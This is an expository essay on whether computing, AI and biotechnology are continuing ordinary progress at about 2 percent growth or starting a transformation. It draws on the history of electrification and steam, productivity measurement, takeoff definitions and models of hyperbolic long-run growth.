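# Gradual transformation through computing and biotechnology, and how to recognise it

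## What is being asked, and the measures used to answer it

Computing has improved quickly and fairly steadily since the 1940s, and biotechnology since the 1970s. Economists, historians and writers on the future disagree about whether this improvement continues the technological progress that has raised incomes since the nineteenth century or is the early part of something larger. The question belongs mostly to economic history and growth economics, which have long had to distinguish turning points from good decades, and to futures studies, the academic field concerned with long-run possibilities. Artificial intelligence (AI) is relevant as the newest branch of computing.

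The answer is not obvious because computing costs and incomes have changed at very different rates. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist William Nordhaus (2017) found that the inflation-adjusted cost of a standard computation fell at an average rate of 53 percent a year between 1940 and 2014. US income per person, meanwhile, kept growing at about 2 percent a year, as it has for some 150 years.

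Nordhaus describes the 53 percent as a yearly fall in cost, but 74 years of such falls would cut the cost by a factor of a trillion trillion, and his chart of costs covers only sixteen powers of ten. The number fits the chart if a dollar bought 53 percent more computing each year, which means the price fell by about 35 percent a year. Even at that slower rate, a dollar in 2014 bought more than forty trillion times as much computation as in 1940. Over the same period, income growing at 2 percent a year would multiply by a little over four.

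Other measures of computing show much the same trend. The number of transistors on a chip of a given size doubled every two years from the 1970s to the 2010s, a pattern known as Moore's law. Nordhaus thought that growth in the speed of single chips might have slowed in the decade before he wrote, but that parallel computing and better software had made up for it. He estimated that supercomputer speed grew 82 percent a year from 2007 to 2016. The newest stage of computing is large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis report that the price of using them has fallen roughly a thousandfold (abstract in Taylor (2026), *Summer 2026 Journal of Economic Perspectives Freely Available Online*). The cost of reading DNA has also dropped steeply.

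US output per person has also grown steadily. Charles Jones (2023), in *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth*, plots it on a scale where equal distances mean equal percentage changes, and a straight line rising at 2 percent a year fits it very well. Growth was faster in some decades than in others, and the figures before 1929 come from historical estimates rather than the national accounts. Even so, the arrival of the computer is not visible in the plot. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that a desktop machine now has 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive. The reason growth has stayed so steady is disputed.

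### What "transformation" can mean

People who seem to disagree about whether a transformation is under way are often using the word for different things.

Economists tend to use "transformation" to mean a lasting rise in the economic growth rate. The Industrial Revolution is the standard example, because it began a period of self-sustaining growth that has not ended. The United States has seen no transformation by this definition since the 1870s.

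Most other people would find that absurd, because by transformation they mean a change in what an economy produces and how people live, which can happen at the usual growth rate. Thomas Edison began his experiments with electric light in the 1870s. Within fifty years electricity had remade factories and city life, and aeroplanes, antibiotics, transistors and the internet followed. Jones lists these inventions in a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), and adds that apparently none of them changed the long-run growth rate. Even so, growth of 2 percent a year multiplies income nearly twentyfold over 150 years.

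A transformation could also be a change in human beings themselves, or in who controls society. A treatment that gave the average person several more decades of healthy life would count, whatever its effect on output, and so would a surveillance system that made a government impossible to remove. The closest definition in the AI literature is from the political scientist Allan Dafoe, who wrote in 2018 that transformative AI could bring "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power". Growth statistics are designed to measure wealth, and they capture welfare only partly and power hardly at all.

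A different way of dividing the subject goes by size. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, start from the idea of practically irreversible change, meaning change that no motivated group could undo, with the will, knowledge and resources it had, once the change had happened. They then ask how broad the change is and how extreme, and arrive at three levels:

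- Narrowly transformative AI changes one domain for good, as nuclear weapons changed warfare.
- Transformative AI changes most important aspects of life, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did. A rise in productivity across the economy is a key sign of it.
- Radically transformative AI shifts the very measures of human progress, as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did.

Economists call electricity and the combustion engine general-purpose technologies because they spread to most sectors, keep improving and prompt further inventions in the sectors that use them. According to Jones's evidence, they changed how people lived without raising the growth rate. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone count economic growth among their measures of progress, so a lasting rise in growth would fall under radically transformative AI.

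The scheme captures changes in power poorly. It classes nuclear weapons as "narrow" because their effects were concentrated in a few domains, though few inventions have mattered more for who can threaten whom. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone give AI-driven surveillance as an example of narrow transformation, but acknowledge that its effects could be far wider if it led to lasting authoritarian rule.

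Two of their points are relevant to any gradual transformation. They find no agreement that a single technology has ever produced change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Such change seems to have come from clusters of technologies, along with other social factors. They also leave open whether smaller transformations come first and serve as a warning.

### Productivity, and two kinds of gain

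The most common measure of technological progress is labour productivity, which the US Bureau of Labor Statistics defines as output per hour worked, corrected for inflation. It can rise because workers have better methods, more schooling or simply more machines.

Total factor productivity is an attempt to measure changes in production methods more directly. Statisticians subtract the combined growth in measured inputs, chiefly labour and capital, from the growth in output. The remainder, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics calls "the unexplained portion", is growth in total factor productivity. If a firm buys computers and its staff produce more per hour, its labour productivity has risen, but its total factor productivity has risen only if output grew by more than the extra equipment accounts for.

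Total factor productivity is a remainder, so it includes much besides invention. In a stylised account of US growth since the 1950s, Jones attributes 1.3 of the 2 percentage points of yearly growth per person to this remainder, 0.5 to rising education and other human capital, and 0.2 to a larger share of the population in work. He assigns 0.3 of the 1.3 points to a better allocation of resources, which is a real gain but not a new technology. This includes the opening of skilled professions to women and others whom employers had shut out.

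The distinction between a level effect and a growth effect matters more than either measure. A level effect makes the economy larger once, while a growth effect makes it grow faster from then on. Conversable Economist, the blog of the economist Timothy Taylor, gives the example of all software, which accounts for about 2 percent of US spending, becoming free. Output would rise as firms and households took all the software they wanted, but the rise would be finite, and software can become free only once.

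A level effect can look exactly like a growth effect while it is happening. If an economy growing at 2 percent a year receives a one-off gain of 10 percent spread over ten years, it will grow at about 3 percent for that decade, then return to 2 percent and stay 10 percent larger than it would have been. If its growth rate instead rises permanently to 3 percent, it will also be about 10 percent larger after ten years, and no one could tell the two cases apart from output alone. After fifty years, the permanent rise will have made the economy 63 percent larger. A good decade of productivity figures is therefore weak evidence for a lasting change in growth.

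### Doubling times and the slow takeoff

Growth rates are easier to grasp as doubling times. Something that grows by a fraction *g* each year doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years. The usual shortcut, dividing 70 by the percentage rate, works well only at low rates. At 100 percent it gives 0.7 years instead of one.

| Growth per year | Years to double | Size after 20 years, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
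| 2 percent | 35 | 1.5 |
| 3 percent | 23 | 1.8 |
| 19 percent | 4 | 32 |
| 100 percent | 1 | about 1 million |

The last two rows come from a debate about AI. "Takeoff" there means AI's transition from a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one. People argued for years about whether it would be slow or fast without agreeing on what those words meant. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had used "slow" for a takeoff lasting decades or centuries. In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test that anyone could apply to output data. According to AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), his test counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles.

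The definition depends on the word "complete". If output doubles in a single year, it will also have doubled over any four-year period containing that year, unless it shrank in the other years. So the four years have to end before the one-year doubling begins. In the table's terms, world output must grow by an average of 19 percent a year for four years before it grows by 100 percent in one.

A slow takeoff in this sense could still feel abrupt. The LessWrong essay *A slow takeoff might still look fast* works through a simple case in which AI can fully replace human labour, so that total output is AI output plus human output, and AI output triples every year. Total output first doubles within a single year when AI goes from matching human output to producing three times as much. Four years before that doubling began, AI was producing about 1 percent of what humans did. If human output stays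 flat, total output grows by roughly 2, 7, 20 and 50 percent in those four years, and by 100 percent in the next. Growth over the four years falls just short of a doubling, and a little ordinary growth in human output is enough to complete it. The case therefore counts as a slow takeoff, even though an economist would have seen nothing unusual for the first year or so.

A doubling of world output in four years, as in a slow takeoff, is also far outside modern experience. An economy growing at 3 percent a year, the starting rate Christiano used in describing takeoff, grows by about an eighth in that time. Single countries have had short bursts of very rapid growth during war or recovery, but the test concerns the whole world. The long-run US trend of 2 percent annual growth per person is far below that pace, even with population growth added.

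Earlier speed-ups were more gradual, and nearly all would count as slow. AI Impacts searched estimates of world output reaching far back into prehistory for any doubling that was not preceded by another taking at most four times as long. The Industrial Revolution did not qualify, and the only two apparent cases were before 3000 BC, a period for which records are sparse.

Not everyone accepts output as the right measure of takeoff. Christiano described the fast alternative as growth going from 3 percent a year to 3,000 percent without stopping at 30. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI would probably kill everyone, replied that this was not his view. He expected growth to stay at about 5 percent right up until the catastrophe, in which case growth data would give no warning of it.

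### The main answers

- Computing, AI included, is the latest in a line of general-purpose technologies that have kept growth near 2 percent, and it will probably go on doing so.
- Growth has been accelerating for thousands of years, so the steady last century and a half is a poor guide to the next one.
- A slow takeoff has already begun, and will become plain in output only later.
- Computing and biotechnology belong to a single change in how humans produce, comparable to the coming of farming and of industry; the historian Leonid Grinin calls it the cybernetic revolution.
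- The deepest changes are happening in health, human capacities and the distribution of power, where output figures would largely miss them.
- The choice between continuity and rupture is a false one: Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, holds that AI continues fifty years of computing, resembles the Industrial Revolution in its effects on work, and carries risks like those of nuclear weapons, all at the same time.

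## The case that this is ordinary progress

The case for continuity rests on precedent. Steam engines, electric motors and computers each took decades to affect output noticeably, and US growth stayed near 2 percent a year as the last two spread. On this view, AI will also change a great deal, but slowly, and leave the growth rate about where it was.

### What makes a technology general-purpose

Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg introduced the idea of a general-purpose technology in a 1992 working paper. Their three criteria are that the technology spreads widely, improves steadily and leads its users to make further inventions. Jovanovic and Rousseau use these criteria to compare electricity with information technology.

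The last criterion matters most for growth. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, quote the original paper's example of the electric motor. Motors saved some energy, but the larger gain came when firms designed better factories around them. Users of microelectronics later built their own advances around the chip in a similar way. Progress in the core technology thus makes research more productive in the industries that use it.

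Computing clearly meets all three criteria, but so do many other technologies. In their 2005 book *Economic Transformations*, Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar counted 24 general-purpose technologies, starting with the domestication of plants and animals. The list also includes bronze, writing, printing, the three-masted sailing ship, the railway, electricity, the computer and the internet. It ends with biotechnology and nanotechnology, which the book describes as still emerging.

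The same economists later tightened their definition. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, give six characteristics:

- The technology develops together with a cluster of supporting technologies, as computers help engineers to design better chips.
- It makes many further inventions possible.
- Some of those inventions change economic, political or social life.
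- It has no close substitutes.
- People use it across most of the economy.
- It starts out crude and grows more complex.

Because of the last characteristic, a general-purpose technology rarely has a clear starting date. The electronic computer was clearly not one in 1950 and clearly was by 1990, but people can disagree about the years in between.

None of the six characteristics concerns growth, and the omission is deliberate. If economists defined these technologies by their effect on output, they could not ask whether such technologies always have one. Bekar and colleagues offer the laser as a test case. Astronomers, surgeons and supermarkets all use lasers, often for things that nothing else can do, yet lasers caused no upheaval in the wider economy. Bekar and colleagues say this is because lasers fitted into shops, hospitals and laboratories as they already were. A general-purpose technology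 can therefore change large parts of life without raising the growth rate, so a list of everything computers have changed is not evidence that growth is about to change too.

David and Wright worried that such lists were getting too long. They suggested that history may be too short to contain so many separate revolutions, and that some entries may be branches of others. This matters less for the question of growth than it might seem, because nobody has useful output figures for bronze. The useful precedents are steam and electricity, for which economic historians can measure both the spread of the technology and its effects.

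### The electric motor

In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in the *New York Times Book Review*, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics" (quoted in Reed College's *Case of the Day*). This puzzle became known as the Solow paradox.

The economic historian Paul David (1990) answered that an observer in 1900 might have said the same about electric dynamos. David, quoted in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (Pethokoukis, 2023), noted that Edison's lamp and first central power station were about twenty years old in 1900, roughly the age of Intel's first memory chip and microprocessor when he was writing. In 1899 only 3 percent of American homes had electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in factories. Both shares took roughly two more decades to reach half.

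The way factories worked before helps explain why it took so long. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how a single steam engine or water wheel turned iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion from these line shafts to shorter shafts, and from those to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of where the work would best be done. The entire system turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and an engine breakdown could stop the factory.

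Factories probably first used electric motors to drive machinery in 1883. For the next decade or so, owners mostly replaced the steam engine with a motor and left everything else alone. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, one motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts. Power could now come from a distant river, but the work on the factory floor went on as before.

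The next step was group drive, in which a motor turned a short shaft for a cluster of machines. This cut friction and let one part of the plant run while another stood idle. Only unit drive, which gave every machine its own motor, eliminated the shafts. Walls and roofs no longer had to carry heavy overhead equipment, so firms could put up light, single-storey buildings. Firms could also arrange machines in the order materials moved through them, and change one department without shutting down the others. According to David and Wright, these savings went well beyond energy costs.

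Owners still had good reasons to wait. Unit drive paid best in a new building, but most firms had an old plant that still worked, and scrapping it to save on power and handling would have lost money. Electricity from the utilities was also expensive until about 1914–17, when its real price began to fall substantially as large power stations and regional networks replaced small local plants. And somebody had to work out the details of the new design for each industry, which David stressed meant building up a body of factory architects and electrical engineers with experience of the new methods.

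The gains arrived in the 1920s, when firms were investing heavily in new plant. Electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50 percent in 1919 to nearly 80 percent in 1929. In the figures Devine uses, manufacturing output per hour rose by 12 percent in the ten years to 1919 and by 72 percent in the next ten. Output per unit of capital had been falling for forty years, but in that decade it rose by half. David and Wright found faster growth in total factor productivity in 13 of 14 major branches of manufacturing, as one would expect if the gains had a common cause.

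Changes in the labour market were a common cause alongside electricity. The First World War and then the immigration laws of 1921 and 1924 ended mass immigration from Europe, and the real hourly wage of industrial workers in the 1920s was 50 to 70 percent above its level a decade earlier. Employers hired more selectively and kept workers longer. David and Wright also estimated how far the industries that adopted unit drive fastest had pulled ahead of the rest. *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Crafts, 2001) reports their result: unit drive added 2.4 percentage points a year to productivity growth in manufacturing. Total factor productivity growth there had jumped from 0.5 to 5.3 percent a year, so electricity explains about half of the jump. That is a very large effect for one technology, but the timing of the surge depended partly on wages and investment, so we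 cannot assume the same forty-year delay for computers.

### Steam was slower still

The economic historian Nicholas Crafts measured steam with the method that other economists had used for computers. Growth accounting, as the method is called, credits a new technology with two contributions to growth:

- the share of national income that goes to owners of the new equipment, multiplied by the growth of that equipment per worker;
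- the share of output that comes from the new industry, multiplied by the growth of total factor productivity in that industry.

If the technology also makes other industries more productive, as unit drive did, that spillover is a third contribution and much harder to measure.

*Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) shows how little such a technology can add to growth. In constant prices, a horsepower of steam cost about £7.90 a year in 1870 and £4.00 in 1910. British firms were using about 9.7 million steam horsepower by 1910, so the saving came to nearly £38 million, or 1.84 percent of national output. Spread over forty years, this is about 0.05 percentage points of growth a year.

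Steam's effect was even smaller earlier. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but steam did not supply as much power as water in Britain until 1830, when steam engines made up about 1.5 percent of the capital stock. Crafts cites an estimate that without Watt's invention British national income in 1800 would have been only about 0.1 percent lower. Water power stayed cheap, and the early low-pressure engines burned too much coal. Watt's engine used less than half as much coal as its predecessor for the same power, and the high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century used less than half as much as Watt's, but they required better boilers. Steam's main effect on productivity therefore came about 80 years after Watt's patent. *Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts 2004), the published version of the study, puts the peak at about 100 years after it.

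| Technology | Starting point | Strongest effect | Contribution to yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam in Britain | Watt's patent, 1769 | 1850–1875 | below 0.7 points throughout |
| Electricity in the US | power stations, early 1880s | 1920s | about 1 point in the 1920s, perhaps a third of that before |
| Computing and communications in the US | microprocessor, about 1970 | late 1990s (figures end in 2000) | about 0.7 points to 1995, then more than 1.4 |

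The figure of 1 point for the 1920s combines Crafts's 0.3 points for electrical equipment with the spillover to manufacturing, which was then about 30 percent of the economy.

Crafts concluded that computers were contributing more to growth before 1995 than steam ever had, and had got there sooner. For him, the real puzzle behind the Solow paradox was why economists had expected so much more. Official price indices adjust for improvements in computers, but nobody has made the same adjustment for steam engines. Crafts thinks this exaggerates the difference only somewhat. A more basic limit is that growth accounting measures a technology's contribution but doesn't measure how much slower growth would have been without it, since investors without steam would have put their money into something else.

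### Why productivity can fall before it rises

Much of what a firm must do to use computers well leaves nothing that statisticians can count the way they can count a rebuilt factory. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson worked out the consequences in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021).

Suppose a firm has a hundred workers and produces a hundred units a year. It buys new software, and for a year ten of the workers do nothing but retrain colleagues, tidy up data and redesign procedures. Output falls to 90 while hours stay the same, so measured productivity drops by 10 percent. This understates the firm's productivity, because the ten workers have produced an asset, a better way of working, that the national accounts mostly leave out. When they return to their usual jobs and output climbs to 112, measured productivity jumps, but part of the jump is the return on that unrecorded investment.

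A graph of measured productivity therefore dips and then rises, roughly in the shape of a J. Leaving out the new assets makes output look too small, while leaving out the stock of existing ones makes inputs look too small. Early on, firms add to the stock quickly and the first error is larger, so the figures understate productivity growth. Later, the stock is large and additions slow, so the figures overstate it.

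Brynjolfsson and his co-authors used stock-market values to estimate this unrecorded investment. If investors value firms at far more than their recorded assets, and the excess tends to be larger at firms that spend more on computers, the excess may be investors' estimate of the unrecorded investment. After correcting for such investment related to hardware and software, they found that US total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent higher than in the official figures.

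The J-curve correction of 15.9 percent is large, though it relies on share prices, which also move for reasons unrelated to reorganisation. Spread over forty years, it comes to less than 0.4 percentage points a year, which is limited support for the idea of a hidden transformation. The J-curve can explain why computing looked disappointing for so long, but growth rates remain familiar even after the correction.

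### Keeping growth at 2 percent

Anyone who argues for continuity still has to explain why growth stayed so steady while such different inventions came and went. Charles Jones suggests that the great inventions kept growth from slowing. In his account, each technology supports growth for some decades, then contributes less as the next one takes over. In slides from February 2026, he says that under this view AI is the latest great idea, which may let the economy "maintain 2% growth for a while longer". He calls the view pessimistic but possible.

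If this is right, the growth rate stayed flat only because new technologies kept arriving, and growth would have faded in the early twentieth century without electricity and towards the end of the century without computers. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil also holds that individual technologies surge, level off and are succeeded by others, but he thinks each surge is steeper than the one before. US income since 1870 fits Jones's version better.

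This explanation has two difficulties. The first is that growth should slow visibly in the gaps between technologies. Writers on general-purpose technologies have pointed to one such slowdown, in late nineteenth-century Britain, after steam's main contribution and before electricity's. But Crafts reports that proper statistical tests show at most a slight weakening of the trend. The second is that unrelated inventions have no obvious reason to produce a straight line unless something regulates their flow. Jones's own work suggests that research effort might do so, since new ideas have become harder to find but the number of people looking for them has grown enough to roughly compensate. In that case the great technologies are results of a growing research effort, and their spacing is less of a coincidence.

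Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, agrees that successive technologies have sustained progress but thinks the current ones are contributing less. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he argued that the century after 1870 was special. Electricity, running water, the car and modern medicine changed nearly everything about daily life, and most of those changes, such as no longer having to carry water from a well, could happen only once. Computing, in Gordon's view, has transformed a narrower range of activities, chiefly entertainment, communication and the handling of information. He once asked readers to choose between keeping indoor plumbing with the technology of 2002, and having every gadget invented since then but no running water.

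Gordon's estimates support his argument. He estimates that US total factor productivity grew by about 1.9 percent a year from 1920 to 1970 and by 0.6 percent from 1970 to 1994. The internet boom raised growth to about 1 percent for a decade, after which it fell to 0.4 percent. This slowdown conflicts less with the 2 percent line than it seems to, because income per person can keep rising steadily while productivity growth falls if more people take paid jobs, as American women did in those decades. But the share of people who work can't keep rising forever, so Gordon expected income growth to slow as well.

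Jovanovic and Rousseau disagreed with an earlier statement of Gordon's pessimism and found the eras of electricity and information technology broadly similar. They also forecast that growth in the first half of the twenty-first century would exceed that of the 1950s and 1960s. So far it has not, so Gordon's pessimism has been more accurate on this point.

In *The Past and the Future of Innovation* (2017), the economic historian Joel Mokyr objects to judging progress by total factor productivity (TFP), a habit he calls "TFP-fetishism". He argues that output statistics suited an economy of wheat and steel but miss more and more as production shifts to services and digital goods. This matters only if the gap is growing, because a constant gap would leave the trend intact. Mokyr gives reasons for thinking the gap has widened but doesn't estimate by how much, and Gordon's slowdown is large enough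 to need an estimate. He also finds the pessimists inconsistent, since it is hard to worry both that machines are about to replace workers and that output per worker has stopped rising.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, applied this way of thinking to AI in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They call AI "normal" because they expect that people and institutions will decide how to use it, and that its effects will unfold over decades. The word does not mean minor, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

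Their argument depends on separating stages that public discussion often treats as one. Researchers invent a method, such as a better language model. Companies then develop products with it. People and firms adopt the products, and finally organisations change how they work to benefit from them. Progress at the first stage can be very fast without speeding up the last, because reorganisation depends on how quickly people learn, firms restructure and regulators write rules. Where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, there are good reasons to go slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the electrification of factories as a precedent.

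By late 2026 there is some evidence to test this. 22 percent of firms in the US Census Bureau's survey report using AI. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, has 1.2 billion weekly users, or about one person in seven worldwide.

ChatGPT has reached a seventh of humanity in under four years, which is hard to reconcile with slow adoption. Electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of factory power sixteen years after the first one drove a machine in a factory. The obvious reason for the difference is that a chatbot needs no new building. It runs on phones and computers that people already own, over existing networks, and in that respect it resembles the laser more than the electric motor.

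Narayanan and Kapoor anticipated this kind of reply. They discussed a survey in which 40 percent of American adults were using generative AI in August 2024. Most of them used it rarely, and it accounted for between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of working hours. The number of users is therefore a poor measure of how much they use the product. They made a similar point about the common claim that generative AI spread faster than the personal computer, because a computer was a serious expense in the early 1980s and a chatbot is free to try.

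The Census figure needs the same caution. It measures how many firms use AI at all, so it counts a firm that drafts the occasional email with a chatbot the same as one that has rebuilt its customer service around AI. The old figures for electric motors at least measured how much of the work the motors did, but even those included the mill in Taftville, where a motor had replaced the engine and nothing else had changed. Some of the 22 percent are presumably at that stage too, but the survey's headline figure cannot show how many, which is what we would most like to know.

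The claim has only partly held up. People have taken up AI far faster than earlier general-purpose technologies, so the expectation that access would spread slowly was wrong. Nearly four-fifths of firms still report no use at all, which makes adoption by firms slower than the spread of chatbots but faster than that of motors. The claim about reorganisation, which matters most for growth, is largely untested. One or two years of good productivity figures would not settle it, because a one-off gain looks the same at first as a lasting rise.

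### Whether this machine is different

Nordhaus, though not enthusiastic about the idea of runaway growth, remarked that computers could replace the intelligence behind the work, whereas earlier machines multiplied what human workers could do. If so, the case for ordinary progress is weaker, because the steam engine and the electric motor may be poor precedents. People still had to design, supervise and improve everything with those machines.

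Jones gives a partial answer in the article that Conversable Economist quotes. He points out that many past technologies, such as better scientific instruments, also automated parts of research. Computers took over calculation, which had been skilled mental work, but the rate of economic growth did not change. As long as people must still do some essential part of a job, that part limits how fast the whole job gets done, so replacing most of the intelligence in a process is very different from replacing all of it.

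But that argument is about partial automation, and Nordhaus's remark concerns what happens when automation is nearly complete. Factories took forty years to electrify partly because few engineers and architects understood the new designs. A machine that can do an engineer's thinking would ease that shortage. It could also help to redesign procedures, train staff and write the software that links new systems to old ones. Other causes of delay would remain. An old plant that still works is cheap to keep, however good the plans for its replacement. Power stations take years to build, and regulators and managers may be in no hurry. I expect shorter delays in software and office work than in manufacturing, but the history of motors and steam doesn't show how much shorter.

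Jones has done more than any other economist to publicise the 2 percent line, but he does not assume it will hold for ever. In the abstract of *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, he calls it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will make growth accelerate, though he expects the large gains to come late. In his slides, he says AI will probably change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

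### How long to wait

A theory that allows for delays of forty to a hundred years is hard to refute. Its defenders can say that the technology has matured if productivity rises, that firms are still reorganising if it stays flat, and that firms are investing in things statisticians do not count if it falls. Bekar and colleagues deny that their theory predicts any particular effect on growth. Only the earliest formal models implied that a slowdown and a surge must follow a new technology, and economists had built those models to produce that result. This is a reasonable defence of the concept, but it means we cannot predict future growth from AI's status as a general-purpose technology.

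Hindsight also makes the theory look stronger than it is, because historians study the technologies that succeeded. Bekar and colleagues mention hydrogen fuel cells, which had many of the right characteristics but never became efficient enough to spread. Twenty years in, a technology that will eventually get the factories it needs can look the same as one that never will.

This difficulty is greatest when deciding where to start counting. If AI is a stage of computing, the count began with the microprocessor around 1970. The forty years then ended around 2010, and the productivity surge expected from David's comparison had come in the late 1990s and faded within a decade. If AI is a new general-purpose technology, the count may have restarted in 2022, and on electricity's timetable a failure to raise productivity before the 2060s would prove little. Bekar and colleagues hold that such technologies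 seldom have a definite starting date, so defenders and critics of the ordinary-progress view can each choose either date.

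## The case that growth has been accelerating for millennia

US income per person has grown about 2 percent a year for about 150 years, but that rate cannot extend much further back. In an essay for Roots of Progress, Jason Crawford repeats a calculation by the economist Paul Romer. If income per person was $40,000 in 2000 and had grown 2 percent a year for the previous thousand years, it would have been a hundredth of a cent in the year 1000. Nobody can live on that, so growth must once have been far slower. Crawford and others think growth has been speeding up for as long as there have been people, and that modern technology is the latest stretch of this acceleration, which would make the steady growth of the past 150 years the part that needs explaining.

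The acceleration shows in how long world output took to double. In the estimates that the essay *Hyperbolic growth* uses, the first doubling after the year 0 took about 1,000 years. The next seven, ending in 1975, took 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years. After that the doublings stopped getting shorter. The next one took 20 years, and David Roodman finds in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) that output doubled again between 2000 and 2019.

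In *The False Calm Before Steam*, the economic historian Brad DeLong tries to estimate the growth of technology with an index that multiplies average income by the square root of population. If the population quadruples and average income stays the same, the index doubles. It rises because feeding four times as many people from the same land takes better methods.

| Period | Growth of technology per year |
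|---|---|
| 48,000–8000 BC | 0.002 percent |
| 8000–3000 BC | 0.005 percent |
| 3000–1000 BC | 0.03 percent |
| 1000 BC–AD 150 | 0.06 percent |
| 150–800 | 0.007 percent |
| 800–1500 | 0.056 percent |
| 1500–1770 | 0.17 percent |
| 1770–1870 | 0.33 percent |
| since 1870 | at least 2.1 percent |

DeLong calls these figures guesses. They rise overall, but with a pause of several centuries after the height of the Roman Empire. By far the largest jump in percentage points comes in 1870.

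### Why hyperbolic growth reaches infinity

A savings account at a fixed interest rate grows exponentially because the rate does not depend on the balance. Growth is hyperbolic if the rate rises with the size of the thing growing.

In the simplest case, the growth rate is proportional to size. If *y* is the size and *s* a constant, *y* grows at the rate *sy*, so it increases by *sy*² per year. The yearly change in 1/*y* is then −*sy*²/*y*², or −*s*. Since 1/*y* falls by the same amount every year, it reaches zero at a definite date, when *y* becomes infinite.

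For example, an economy that starts out growing at 1 percent a year, and whose growth rate rises in proportion to its size, doubles after 50 years, again after another 25, and again after another 12.5. Infinitely many doublings fit into the first hundred years.

More generally, the growth rate may be *sy*ᴮ, where *B* measures how strongly growth responds to size. If *B* is zero, growth is exponential. If *B* is positive, each doubling is shorter than the last by the same proportion, so size would become infinite in a finite time. The growth rate at any moment is 1 divided by the product of *B* and the years remaining until then, so *B* and the current growth rate determine the date.

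Nothing real becomes infinite, so a hyperbolic formula has to fail before its date arrives. The practical question is how long it stays accurate.

### More people, more ideas

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer gave an explanation of why human populations might grow this way, building on work by the demographer Ronald Lee. It has two steps:

- For most of history people lived near subsistence. When technology improved, the land could feed more people, and the population rose until income per person was back where it had been. Population therefore grew in step with technology.
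- Each person has some small chance of a useful idea, and everyone can use an idea once somebody has had it. Technology therefore grew faster when there were more people.

Together these make the growth rate of population proportional to population, which is the simple case above, with *B* equal to 1. Kremer tested this on estimates of world population going back a million years. Roodman (2020) reports in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* that Kremer estimated *B* at 1.22 for the years up to 1960.

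Kremer also compared regions that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. By 1500 Eurasia and Africa, together the most populous region, had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. This is better evidence for the mechanism than the world total, though four regions make a small sample.

The second step produces the acceleration. Roodman illustrates this with an economy that starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it invests enough to double all four. Doubling the workers, factories and skills doubles output, as building a second copy of the economy would, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. The next generation has four times as much to invest, so each input triples and output grows ninefold, to 36. If technology had stayed fixed,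 output would have risen only in proportion to the other inputs.

Earlier inventions, like population growth, can speed up later invention. Crawford gives the example of the threshing machine, which separates grain from its husk. English royal documents mention the idea in 1636, but early machines bruised the grain or broke down. Reliable ones existed by the late 1700s, but farmers adopted them widely only in the mid-1800s, once machine shops that had been set up to build steam engines could make precise parts and railways could deliver the machines. Crawford thinks inventions have been removing obstacles to later ones in this way, and so speeding up progress, since the Stone Age.

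Output may have accelerated even more sharply than population. According to *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012), the surplus each person produced above subsistence rose roughly in proportion to population. The total surplus therefore grew as the square of population, at least until 1973.

### A population forecast for November 2026

The most famous hyperbolic forecast is older than Kremer's explanation. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. The curve that fitted them best was:

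population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

The number in brackets reaches zero on 13 November 2026, only weeks away, and the predicted population becomes infinite. In 1960 Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* called von Foerster the latest to "cry extinction of the human race". Roodman thinks von Foerster and his colleagues were joking, since they had picked a Friday the 13th. They put the margin of error at five and a half years either way.

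| Year | Formula | Actual population (UN estimates) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.9 billion |
| start of 2026 | 205 billion | 8.3 billion |

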